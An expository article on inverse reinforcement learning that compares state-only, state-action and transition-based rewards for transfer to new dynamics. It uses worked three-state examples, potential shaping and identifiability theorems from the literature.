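# Choosing whether a learned reward depends on states, actions or transitions, when it must transfer to new dynamics

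## The three forms of reward and what transfer requires

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave IRL one of its first treatments in machine learning. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the cost function could be inferred from optimal control behaviour, and to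 economists who tried in the 1970s to recover utilities from choices.

Behaviour cloning, which copies a demonstrator's behaviour directly, is enough for reproducing that behaviour in the same surroundings. A learned reward is useful when the surroundings change. Ng and Russell called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will later drive on city streets. Cao and colleagues point to the Lucas critique in economics, which says that people adapt their decision rules when policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their old behaviour predicts their new behaviour badly. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse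 Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a reward can "in principle" carry over where a cloned policy cannot. Whether it does in practice depends a good deal on which inputs the reward is allowed to have, a modelling choice that is easy to make by default.

### Markov decision processes and a three-state example

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). T is the dynamics of the environment. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent collects on average when it follows the policy from s, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a in s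 and then follows the policy.

A very small environment is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, with certainty. A and B have one action each, which returns the agent to S. The discount is γ = 0.9, and the rewards are R(S) = 0, R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1, collected as the agent leaves the state. An agent that starts in S and always picks a receives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth

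0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 0.9/0.19 = 4.74.

The best available return from S is 4.74, while always picking b earns −4.74. Picking b once and then acting optimally gives Q(S,b) = 2.94. This is 1.8 less than the best return, which is the two-point gap between A and B discounted by one step.

If the two actions swap effects, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, a cloned policy still picks a and earns −4.74, although b would earn 4.74. Someone who knows the three rewards can solve the new problem and pick b.

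Recovering those rewards from a perfectly optimal agent is hopeless, though. The agent would always pick a whether R(A) were 1 or 1,000, and a reward of zero everywhere fits its behaviour too, since every action is then optimal. Much of the theory therefore assumes a noisier demonstrator, one who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ, where entropy measures how spread out the choice of action is. This is maximum causal entropy IRL, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of the problem. The resulting soft-optimal policy is

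π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions a' and Q now counts future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. Better actions are more likely, every action has some probability, and as λ shrinks towards zero the policy approaches the strictly optimal one.

In the example with λ = 1, the two actions at S still differ in Q by 1.8, because the same bonuses follow either one. The agent picks a with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or about 86% of the time. If R(A) were 2 instead of 1, it would pick a about 94% of the time. How often the agent picks the worse action now gives information about the size of the difference in reward.

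Cao and colleagues note that if every state and action keeps recurring, counting eventually recovers both the policy π and the dynamics T. The theory can then treat π and T as known and identify which rewards are consistent with them. It usually treats λ as known too, which is a strong assumption when the expert is human. Villin and colleagues show that their transfer guarantees still hold when λ is wrong, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

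### Reward on states, on actions, on transitions

A state-only reward R(s) depends on the agent's current state. A state-action reward R(s,a) can also depend on the action, so it can penalise the fuel a manoeuvre burns. A transition-based reward R(s,a,s') can also depend on the next state, so it can give the same throw different rewards when it hits and when it misses.

Each form contains the narrower ones as special cases. With n states and k actions in each, R(s) consists of n numbers, R(s,a) of nk and R(s,a,s') of n²k. In the three-state example the counts are 3, 4 and 12, because S has two actions and the other states have one each.

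The literature has no settled convention for what a reward depends on. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper assumed state-only rewards. Cao, Villin, Hao and their colleagues all use state-action rewards, while *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses rewards that depend on full transitions. Results proved for one form do not automatically hold for another, so it helps to check which form a paper uses.

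For someone who is writing down a task, as opposed to learning one, the choice hardly matters, because the forms convert into one another. Going from transitions to state-action pairs takes an average over next states:

R(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s').

An agent that maximises expected reward responds only to this average, so, as Cao and colleagues remark, the next-state argument adds no generality in a fixed MDP. But the average depends on T, so it can change when the dynamics do. Suppose action a in the example reached A only 80% of the time and slipped to B otherwise, and the reward was 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B. The average for (S,a) would be 0.6. If the floor became more slippery and the chance of reaching A fell to 50%, the average would be 0, and a stored value of 0.6 would be wrong.

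The second conversion adds states. An exercise in aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, part of the online companion to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, asks the reader to turn an MDP with R(s,a,s') into one with R(s,a), and that into one with R(s), without disturbing the optimal policies. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works out a construction for the first step:

1. For every transition (s,a,s'), insert an intermediate state. Taking a in s leads there with probability T(s'|s,a), and its only action leads on to s'.
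2. Give the original states zero reward, and put the reward for the transition on the intermediate state, multiplied by γ^(−1/2).
3. Replace the discount γ by √γ, since each old step now takes two.

With γ = 0.9, the new discount is 0.949 and a reward of 1 becomes 1.054. The agent reaches that reward half an original time step later, so discounting brings its value back to 1. Each intermediate state has only one action, so its reward depends on the state alone, and the construction therefore converts R(s,a,s') directly to R(s). The three-state example grows to seven states. Unlike averaging, the construction still works when the dynamics change, provided the designer has included every transition that the new environment allows. The intermediate states keep their rewards, and only the probabilities of reaching them change.

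Skalse and colleagues conclude that the domain of the reward is "usually a formality" for modelling a task. They add that the equivalence may fail for modelling a source of data, because the learner may have no data about the auxiliary states. For example, a log of positions and speeds has no entry for "has just chosen the tiring option". Fitting R(s) to the logged states assumes that the demonstrator's real reward ignores the action and the next state, which may not be true. If the log includes every action and outcome, an analyst could rebuild the auxiliary states from it, but an unrestricted reward on those states is equivalent to R(s,a,s'), even though it is nominally state-only.

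In the example, suppose action a takes effort worth 0.5, but the model falsely assumes that reward depends only on state. The effort lowers the demonstrator's preference for a at S from 1.8 to 1.3, and a state-only reward can match this only by shrinking the gap between A and B from 2 to about 1.44. The inferred reward then fits the demonstrations perfectly but understates the gap between A and B.

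### Potential shaping

Some rewards cannot be distinguished by any behaviour, even when they have the right form. The best-known family of these comes from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards during training to guide a learner. Shaping can backfire, as in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

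Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward of each transition the term

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the dynamics are. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a short argument for this. Along any path, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. After N steps the sum is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), and the first term goes to zero as N grows. Every policy's total therefore shifts by −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state and not on the policy.

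The same reasoning applies from any state onwards, so Q(s,a) falls by Φ(s) for every action. Klassen points out in slides that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. Soft-optimal policies do not change, because the Φ(s) subtracted from every Q-value in a state cancels out of the formula for π.

In the three-state example, take Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. Moving from S to A now gives a reward of 0.9, and moving from A back to S gives 1 − 1 = 0. Moving from S to B gives −0.9, and moving from B back to S gives 0. The agent now receives all of its reward for arriving in A or B, rather than for being there. The best policy from S still has a return of 4.74, and it still goes to A if someone swaps the actions, because the reward depends on which state the agent reaches and not on which action takes it there.

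By the converse in the second half of the 1999 theorem, any change other than potential shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant may produce suboptimal policies, unless one assumes something further about the MDP. Rescaling is harmless for a strictly optimal agent, but it changes how often a soft-optimal agent with fixed λ errs. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that without prior knowledge of the dynamics, potential shaping is the only class of additive changes that preserves the optimal policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a result similar to the first half as early as 1975, and add that the 1999 converse assumed "complete" transition dynamics. Jenner and colleagues weakened that assumption to allow for knowing that some transitions are impossible, and showed that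 under certain conditions on the remaining transitions, potential shaping is still the only safe addition.

The converse concerns changes that must be harmless under a whole range of dynamics. When the dynamics are fixed and known, many more changes are harmless. One is expected shaping, which averages the shaping term over next states under those dynamics, making it a function of state and action. Another is S'-redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues call it, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. Demonstrations from a single environment cannot rule out either kind of change, and neither is generally safe in a different environment.

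### What it means for a reward to transfer

Fu and colleagues supply the definition that most later work builds on. Take a true reward r, a learned reward r' and a set of dynamics. They call r' "disentangled" with respect to r and that set if, for every T in the set,

π*(r',T) = π*(r,T),

where π*(r,T) is the optimal policy for reward r under dynamics T. In plainer terms, a learned reward transfers to new dynamics if the policy that is optimal for it there is also optimal for the true reward. The two versions agree for soft-optimal policies, which are unique. For strictly optimal ones the plain version needs every optimal policy for r' to be optimal for r, or else a reward of zero everywhere would pass.

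The test concerns behaviour, so a learned reward can pass it without matching the true reward's values. The shaped reward above, which gives 0.9 for arriving in A, differs from the true reward on every transition and still transfers to all dynamics. Transfer also depends on which set of dynamics is considered. A reward may transfer to a car with worn tyres but fail on one with reversed steering, so a claim that a reward transfers is of little use unless it specifies the set.

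Fu and colleagues' definition is all or nothing, and they left degrees of failure to future work. Villin and colleagues use a graded version. For each environment in a set, they compute how much less value, under the true reward, the learned reward's optimal policy achieves than the best policy, and they report the largest gap. Their setting has a finite horizon and an entropy bonus, but the idea carries over directly. Suppose there is no bonus and the set contains the three-state environment and its swapped twin. A learned reward that makes action a the best choice in both loses nothing in the first and 4.74 − (−4.74) = 9.47 in the second, so its score is 9.47, however well it fits the demonstrations.

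Hao and colleagues allow the discount and the strength of the entropy bonus to change between training and use, as well as the dynamics. A new discount affects shaping because the theorem requires the shaping term to use the agent's own γ. If the reward was shaped with γ and the new agent uses γ', each transition's reward contains an extra (γ − γ')Φ(s'), which may change the optimal policy. From here on, transfer means that only T changes and the discount stays fixed.

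Set against this definition, the choice of form is a tradeoff between what a reward can express and how much of it the demonstrations determine. Skalse and colleagues observe that narrowing the domain can only reduce the ambiguity, since it removes candidates. In the three-state example with λ = 1, the demonstrations supply one number, the preference of 1.8 for a over b at S. A state-only reward can produce that number only with R(A) − R(B) = 2. A state-action reward has to satisfy

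R(S,a) − R(S,b) + 0.9 (R(A) − R(B)) = 1.8,

and any split between liking the action and liking the destination will do. It can represent a demonstrator who finds a tiring, which the state-only form cannot, but these demonstrations give no way of telling that person from one who merely likes A a little less. A transition-based reward has the same freedom and more besides: eight of its twelve values belong to transitions that never occur in training, and one of those, the reward for taking a and landing in B, is among the first that the swapped environment will call on.

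## Deciding whether the demonstrator cares about actions as well as states

A state-only reward requires the least guesswork and is a good choice if the demonstrator is indifferent to actions. If the demonstrator does care about actions, a state-only reward has to express that preference through the states the actions lead to. The data don't always show when this misrepresents the demonstrator, so the choice also depends on what is known about the demonstrator.

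### What a state-only reward leaves out

Under a state-only reward, an action matters only through the states it leads to. The reward therefore cannot account for effort, fuel or wear unless the state records them. It also cannot represent an objection to the means used to reach a state. For example, some negotiators will persuade a customer to sign but will not lie to get the signature. R(s) cannot represent that if the state records only whether the customer signed. It also cannot represent a patient's preference for a tablet over an injection of the same drug if both lead to the same state.

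Whether a state-only reward R(s) can express a demonstrator's preference depends largely on how detailed the state is. A driver who prefers the coast road to the motorway passes through different places on each road, so a reward on positions can express the preference. If the states are only towns, and the two roads are actions with the same destination, the reward must depend on the action. In either model, R(s) can include a fixed penalty for every step, because the penalty is the same for all actions.

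### An exact test

Cao and colleagues worked out when a state-only reward can account for a soft-optimal policy. Write V(s) for the soft value of a state, meaning expected future rewards plus entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives

λ log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

Now pick a reference action a₀ and subtract its equation from the equation for each other action. V(s) appears in both and drops out. If the reward depends only on the state, it drops out too, which leaves

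λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] V(s').

Theorem 5 in their paper abbreviates this to λΔlog π(a) = γΔT(a)υ. A state-only reward fits the policy if and only if some υ, with one number for each state, solves these equations for all actions at once. The subtraction above proves one direction. For the other, take any solution υ and compute

R(s) = λ log π(a₀|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a₀) υ(s') + υ(s).

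The equations give the same result for any action in place of a₀, so this reward depends only on the state, and it produces the observed policy.

With n states and k actions in each, there are n(k − 1) equations that are not trivially true but only n − 1 useful unknowns, because adding a constant to υ changes nothing. Cao and colleagues' numerical example has 10 states and 5 actions, so it has 40 equations and 9 unknowns. A policy there must satisfy at least 31 separate restrictions before a state-only reward can fit it, and an arbitrary policy would almost certainly violate some of them. However, by Theorem 1 of the same paper, some state-action reward R(s,a) fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a perfect fit from a state-action model is no evidence that the model is right.

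Changing λ or γ only rescales υ and does not affect the test's result, so λ need not be known. The test requires knowing the dynamics and assumes that the demonstrator follows a soft-optimal policy.

If two actions have the same distribution over next states, the right-hand side is zero whatever υ is, so the two actions must be equally likely. Suppose that two buttons both lead to A, and that pressing the stiff one lowers the demonstrator's reward by 1. With λ = 1, the two Q-values differ by 1, so the demonstrator presses the easy button with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73% of the time. No state-only reward fits this behavior, because every such reward predicts an even split. The log-odds, log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, equal the reward difference divided by λ, so they give the difference itself if λ is known.

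Pairs like this are probably the best place to start looking in a real dataset, because they need no estimate of υ. In 100 choices, the standard error of an even split is 5 percentage points, so a 73% share would stand out clearly. Small penalties are much harder to detect. A penalty of 0.1 moves the split only to 52.5%, and detecting that at two standard errors from even would take about 1,600 choices. In the extreme case, the demonstrator treats one button as forbidden and never presses it, so the data give only a lower limit on how much they dislike it. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that every action has a nonzero probability.

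A failed test shows that no state-only reward fits, but not that the demonstrator cares about actions. The log may lack a variable that the demonstrator could see, or the demonstrator may have habits, such as reaching for whatever is on the right, that have little to do with what they want. When no exact solution for υ exists, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which in some sense makes the resulting reward depend on actions as little as possible. No υ can affect the comparison between the two buttons, so there the reward keeps the full difference of 1.

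### The price of control

Control engineers have long treated action costs as a normal part of a problem. In linear-quadratic control, the controller keeps a quantity s near a target by making adjustments a, and the reward is quadratic in both, so that an a² term can charge for large adjustments. Cao and colleagues study a one-dimensional version with dynamics

s' = μ̄ + μ_s s + μ_a a + noise,

where the size of the noise may itself vary with s and a, at rates σ_s and σ_a. The soft-optimal policy is a bell curve centred on k₁s + k₂. A state-only reward fits it if and only if

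k₁ = −(μ_s μ_a + σ_s σ_a)/(μ_a² + σ_a²).

If the noise has a constant size, this reduces to k₁ = −μ_s/μ_a. Substituting it into the dynamics makes the average next state independent of s, so the controller removes the whole deviation in a single step. A controller whose reward doesn't penalize control has no reason to wait, so within this model, anyone who corrects errors gradually must have a reward that penalizes the adjustments.

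For example, if μ_s = μ_a = 1, γ = 0.9 and the demonstrator corrects half of the error at each step, no state-only reward fits. One reward that does fit penalizes each unit of squared error by 1 and each unit of squared adjustment by about 1.64. The inference is harder with real machines, since a car may drift back to the middle of its lane because of momentum. Momentum belongs in the dynamics, and if the model omits it, its effect could be wrongly attributed to a penalty on adjustments.

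### When the test passes and the reward is wrong

In the three-state environment, an undetected action cost can do worse than shrink the inferred gap between A and B. It can reverse it. Keep γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, but let action a cost 1 and lead to A, which has a reward of 2, while b is free and leads to B, which has a reward of 1.5. The demonstrator likes A better than B by 0.5, but not by enough to justify the effort:

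Q(S,a) − Q(S,b) = −1 + 0.9 × (2 − 1.5) = −0.55.

They pick a about 37% of the time. A and B have only one action each, so the test consists of a single equation, −0.55 = 0.9 (υ(A) − υ(B)), which always has a solution. A state-only reward therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly, but only with

R(A) − R(B) = −0.55/0.9 = −0.61.

The true difference is +0.5. The model's estimate wrongly implies that the demonstrator prefers B, but they prefer A and dislike the effort of getting there. More data from this environment would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

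If the destinations are swapped, a leads to B and b leads to A, but a still carries a penalty of 1. Action b then leads to the better state and carries no penalty.

| | Original environment | Destinations swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of b over a, true reward | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Advantage of b over a, inferred reward | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| How often the demonstrator picks a | 37% | 19% |
| How often the inferred reward predicts a | 37% | 63% |

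An agent that optimises the inferred reward always picks a and loses 1.45 on every visit to S. It visits S every second step, so the total discounted loss is 1.45/0.19 = 7.63, out of a best possible return of 9.47.

The same algebra shows which costs go undetected. Suppose the demonstrator's true reward is R(s) + C(s,a), where C is negative for a cost. A state-only reward fits exactly when there are numbers w, one for each state, with

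C(s,a) − C(s,a₀) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] w(s')

for every state and action. In words, the cost goes undetected when it could equally well be a charge on destinations. Here the equation is −1 = 0.9 (w(A) − w(B)), so the charge on A relative to B is 1.11. Subtracting that from the true difference of 0.5 gives the inferred −0.61.

The mistake can show up when the demonstrator chooses between the same destinations from a second state. Suppose that A and B return the agent to S half the time and to a new state S₂ the other half, and that moving from S₂ to either A or B carries no penalty. The demonstrator would pick A 61% of the time at S₂, compared with 37% at S. No single pair of values for A and B can produce both figures, so the test correctly fails. But if moving from S₂ to A also carried a penalty of 1, the two figures would match and the test would pass again. A large environment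 therefore doesn't guarantee that the test will catch the mistake if the penalty always depends only on the destination.

The inferred state-only reward would give the right answer for a second demonstrator, who finds a effortless but has to pay a fee of 1 to enter A. This demonstrator behaves exactly like the first in the original environment. After the swap, b incurs the fee, so a is better by 0.55, as the state-only reward implies. The right action in the new environment therefore depends on why the demonstrator avoided a, even though the demonstrations are the same.

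An engineer may well know whether a penalty comes from using the motor or from being in a particular place, and that knowledge seems more useful here than a better fit. The alternative is to watch the demonstrator after the swap, when the first demonstrator would pick action *a* 19% of the time and the second 63%. Villin and colleagues turn this idea into a method for choosing which dynamics to show the expert next.

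The size of the cost matters too. In this example, any cost below 0.45 would have left the inferred difference between A and B positive, so the agent would still have picked b after the swap. Ignoring actions is therefore a reasonable approximation when action costs are small compared with the differences in reward between destinations, but the demonstrations alone may not show whether the costs are that small.

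### Putting the last action into the state

One repair is to enlarge the state so that it records the last action. Arriving in A by action a and arriving in A by action b then count as different states, and a cost for a becomes a penalty on every state that a has just produced. The agent pays this penalty one step late, so a cost of 1 has to become 1/0.9 = 1.11. In the example, the four enlarged states have these rewards:

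| Location | Last action a | Last action b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 2 |
| B | 0.39 | 1.5 |

This reward is state-only in form, and it gives the right choice in both environments. After the swap, for instance, b is better by 0.9 × (2 − 0.39) = 1.45.

The demonstrations only partly determine the reward on the enlarged states. In the original environment, a always leads to A and b always leads to B, so the demonstrator reaches only two of the four enlarged states. The demonstrations fix the difference between those two at 0.89 − 1.5 = −0.61, which is now correct, so enlarging the state removes the false conclusion about A and B. But they give no information about the other two, which are the ones the swapped environment uses.

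This happens in general, even when no states are missing from the data. If the cost of an action depends on where the agent takes it, the enlarged state has to include the previous location as well as the action. Cao and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment, demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant only if every pair of states is linked by a chain in which each state shares a possible predecessor with the next. Two enlarged states can share a predecessor only if they include the same previous location, so the enlarged states split into unconnected groups, one for each original state. One number per group remains free, so n original states leave n free numbers, exactly as many as a state-action reward leaves free in the original environment.

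Recording only the last action can leave less ambiguity if the same action often leads to the same place from different starting points. It does not help in most of a grid world, because the agent's current cell and its last move already determine the cell it came from.

### Preferences that no reward of these forms can express

Some preferences are about a pattern of behaviour as a whole, and adding the action to the reward is not enough to capture them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They defined one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if it makes all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse. They proved that some of these tasks have no such reward.

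Their simplest practical example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, then every move is optimal in every cell, so an agent that changes direction at every step does just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward if and only if you can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. Any rule that ties the choice in one state to the choice in another fails this condition.

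Such a demonstrator can look aimless to someone learning a reward. Suppose many walkers cross a grid that wraps round at the edges, each keeping to a direction chosen at random at the start. In the pooled data, each direction accounts for a quarter of the moves from every cell. A reward of zero everywhere fits these frequencies perfectly, but it predicts a random walk instead of straight paths.

Abel and colleagues found tasks that no reward could express in nearly all the settings they tested, though the environments were small, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. The share of these sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. In many cases, a suitable reward existed only under a looser definition, where acceptable policies need only be close to optimal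 and better than all the others. Their algorithm uses linear programming to find a suitable reward or report that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. However, it needs the task as an input, and in IRL the task is unknown.

One of their theorems, which bears directly on transfer, shows that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. The three-state example shows a version of this for state-only rewards. Someone who wants action a taken wherever it leads needs R(A) > R(B) in the original environment and R(A) < R(B) in the swapped one. A state-only reward can satisfy either condition but not both. A state-action reward of 1 for taking a in S works in both environments. The theorem is stronger than this example because it covers tasks for which even rewards on full transitions fail.

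Adding information to the state again lets a reward express more preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple construction of additional states resolves a counterexample of this kind. On the grid, the state only needs to record the direction of the last move. A reward of 1 for repeating that direction then makes straight lines optimal, whichever direction the agent starts in. Longer patterns need longer histories, and Abel and colleagues warn that the number of histories grows so quickly with their length that rewards on them may be unreasonable targets for learning.

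### The argument for leaving actions out

Several groups recommend state-only rewards whenever the dynamics will change. Viano, Huang and colleagues argue in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) that a learner should not imitate the expert's actions, because the actions that achieve a goal differ between environments. By analogy, they argue, it should not recover a reward for a particular action, "since the quality of that action depends on the transition dynamics". Zeng, Garcia and colleagues recommend in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) state-only rewards for transfer and state-action rewards for imitating an expert efficiently in the original environment. Zeng, Hong and Garcia add in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2024) that preferences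 over states alone have fewer dimensions, and that estimates of them are less sensitive to the environment in which the expert acted.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that rewards which fit the same demonstrations lead to different behaviour in a new environment, and that methods which pick one of them arbitrarily often fail to generalise. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is one way to choose among them, and a good one if the demonstrator cares only about states.

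Viano and colleagues' argument seems to conflate the quality of an action, which includes everything that follows from it, with its immediate penalty. The quality depends on the dynamics, but the immediate penalty may not. A stiff lever, for example, is still stiff after someone connects it to a different machine. The argument is a sound objection to rewards that have absorbed the consequences of actions in the training environment, but not to rewards that represent the lever's stiffness. The worked example shows what can happen when the model has no separate way to represent that stiffness.

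The theorems usually cited in favour of state-only rewards assume that the true reward is itself state-only, which is much of what is at issue. Under this assumption, Fu and colleagues prove that a learned state-only reward transfers to all dynamics when the dynamics satisfy the linking condition above. In a companion theorem, they conclude that a reward which transfers to all dynamics must be state-only. Without the assumption, this would be false, because a true reward that includes an action cost transfers to all dynamics simply by being the true reward. Even when the true reward is state-only, the theorem needs to exclude rewards that depend on the next state, because potential shaping produces some that also transfer to all dynamics.

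Their smallest experiment has the same limitation. It used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, and a true reward of 1 for taking any action in one state. The state-only model recovered this reward, while a policy trained on the state-action model's reward did only slightly better than random under new dynamics. This is good evidence of how much restricting the reward to states helps when the true reward depends only on states, but the experiment did not test what happens when the true reward also depends on actions.

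Evidence from simulated robots is closer to realistic conditions but harder to interpret. The half-cheetah is a two-legged running robot that many papers use as a benchmark. Its standard reward is forward speed minus a penalty for control effort, so an expert trained on this reward has a reason to care about actions. In the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations, Fu and colleagues' state-only model scored about half as much as their state-action model, but the state-only model in the 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues came within 4% of its state-action counterpart. The effort penalty is therefore unlikely to explain much of the larger gap, and differences between the algorithms probably matter more.

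The right penalty for an action can change with the dynamics, which weakens the case for R(s,a) too. Pressing the accelerator burns fuel in a petrol car but not in an electric one, so a penalty on pressing the pedal would be wrong in the electric car. If the demonstrator cares about fuel, the state could include the amount used in the last step, and the reward could penalize that instead of the pedal. The reward would then depend only on the state and would still apply to a vehicle with different controls. This requires a sensor for fuel use and demonstrations in which fuel use varies independently of the destination.

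## Checking that a state-only reward can be recovered

A state-only reward can capture what the demonstrator wants if they care only about states, or if the state records enough information. Even then, other state-only rewards may fit the demonstrations just as well as the true one, and some of them give the wrong behaviour under new dynamics. Whether such rewards exist depends on the training dynamics, not the demonstrator, so anyone who knows those dynamics can check before collecting demonstrations.

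### The shaping that survives

Let R be the true reward and R + φ another state-only reward that produces the same soft-optimal policy. Fu and colleagues begin with the observation that two sets of Q-values give the same policy exactly when they differ by an amount f(s) that depends on the state alone. The values V(s) then differ by f(s) too. Writing each Q-value as a reward plus a discounted next value gives

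R(s) + φ(s) + γE[V(s') − f(s') | s,a] = R(s) + γE[V(s') | s,a] − f(s),

and after cancelling,

φ(s) = γE[f(s') | s,a] − f(s).

This is expected shaping with f as the potential. A state-action reward can absorb it for any f. A state-only reward can absorb it only if the right-hand side is the same for every action, that is, only if all the actions available in a state lead to the same average value of f. A constant f always meets this requirement, and it only adds a constant to the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the data therefore determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant f meets the requirement.

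If φ were the agent's whole reward, every action would be equally good in every state. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) studies the reverse problem of recovering the dynamics from optimal actions, and proves that adding such a state reward to any state-action reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged. The ambiguity therefore affects strictly optimal demonstrators as well as soft-optimal ones.

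In the three-state environment, f(A) must equal f(B), while f(S) can be anything. Taking f(S) = 0 and f(A) = f(B) = 2.22 gives φ(S) = 2 and φ(A) = φ(B) = −2.22.

| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Alternative with the same behaviour | 2 | −1.22 | −3.22 |

The alternative reward is 2 higher in S and 2.22 lower one step later, which cancels exactly after discounting. The agent has to pass through A or B next, and the reward is lowered by the same amount in both, so no choice changes. The best return from S is also still 4.74.

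The alternative reward also still works after a and b are swapped, because the agent still alternates between S and the other two states. It fails when the agent can avoid the deduction in those two states. Suppose b later keeps the agent in S. Under the alternative reward, staying in S is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 4.74 for going back and forth to A, so the agent stays. Its true return is then 0 instead of 4.74.

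The reward fits the demonstrations equally well if we add any amount c to S, not only 2, and subtract c/0.9 from A and B. The agent stays in S whenever c is above 0.47, so a learning algorithm that picks one of these rewards arbitrarily may pick a harmful one.

### The decomposability theorem

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, under which state-only rewards transfer to all dynamics, requires the training dynamics to be decomposable. This requirement is meant to exclude such cases. Two states are "1-step linked" if some state can reach both in one step, and states joined by a chain of these links also count as linked. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

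The proof compares a true and a learned reward, both state-only, that give the same policy in training. It has four steps:

1. The two rewards give the same policy, so they differ by φ(s) = γE[f(s') | s,a] − f(s) for some f.
2. φ(s) does not depend on the action, so f must have the same value at every state that s can lead to.
3. Two 1-step linked states share a predecessor, so f is equal at both. Chains of links extend this to all states, which makes f a constant k.
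4. The difference φ is then −(1 − γ)k everywhere, and adding a constant to the reward changes no behaviour under any dynamics.

The three-state environment fails the condition. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but S is not linked to any other state because A and B lead only to S. Fu and colleagues use this same layout, without discounting, in the proof of their companion theorem about rewards that depend on actions, so Theorem 5.1 does not cover their illustration.

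They suggest one way to satisfy the condition: add a self-transition at every state of an environment in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Each state can then lead to itself as well as to its successors, which links it to them, and chains of these links connect all the states.

### Equal averages are not equal values

Step 2 of the proof is correct when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, only the *average* of f must be the same for every action, so f can differ between the possible next states.

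Cao and colleagues noticed that the theorem does not state precisely what the actions must be able to do. Their counterexample is an environment with a single action, which can lead from any state to any other. Every pair of states shares a predecessor, so the dynamics are decomposable. But the agent has no choices, so it behaves the same way under every reward.

The problem can also arise when the agent does have choices. Change the three-state environment so that b reaches B half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in S. S now leads to all three states, so the dynamics are decomposable. The requirement on f is

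f(A) = ½ f(S) + ½ f(B),

which f(S) = 0, f(A) = 1 and f(B) = 2 satisfy. The corresponding φ is 0.9 for S, −1 for A and −2 for B, so the rewards R(S) = 0.9, R(A) = 0 and R(B) = −3 explain the behaviour as well as the true ones. An agent that could choose to stay in S would again do so, since staying is worth 9 under these rewards and alternating with A is worth 4.74.

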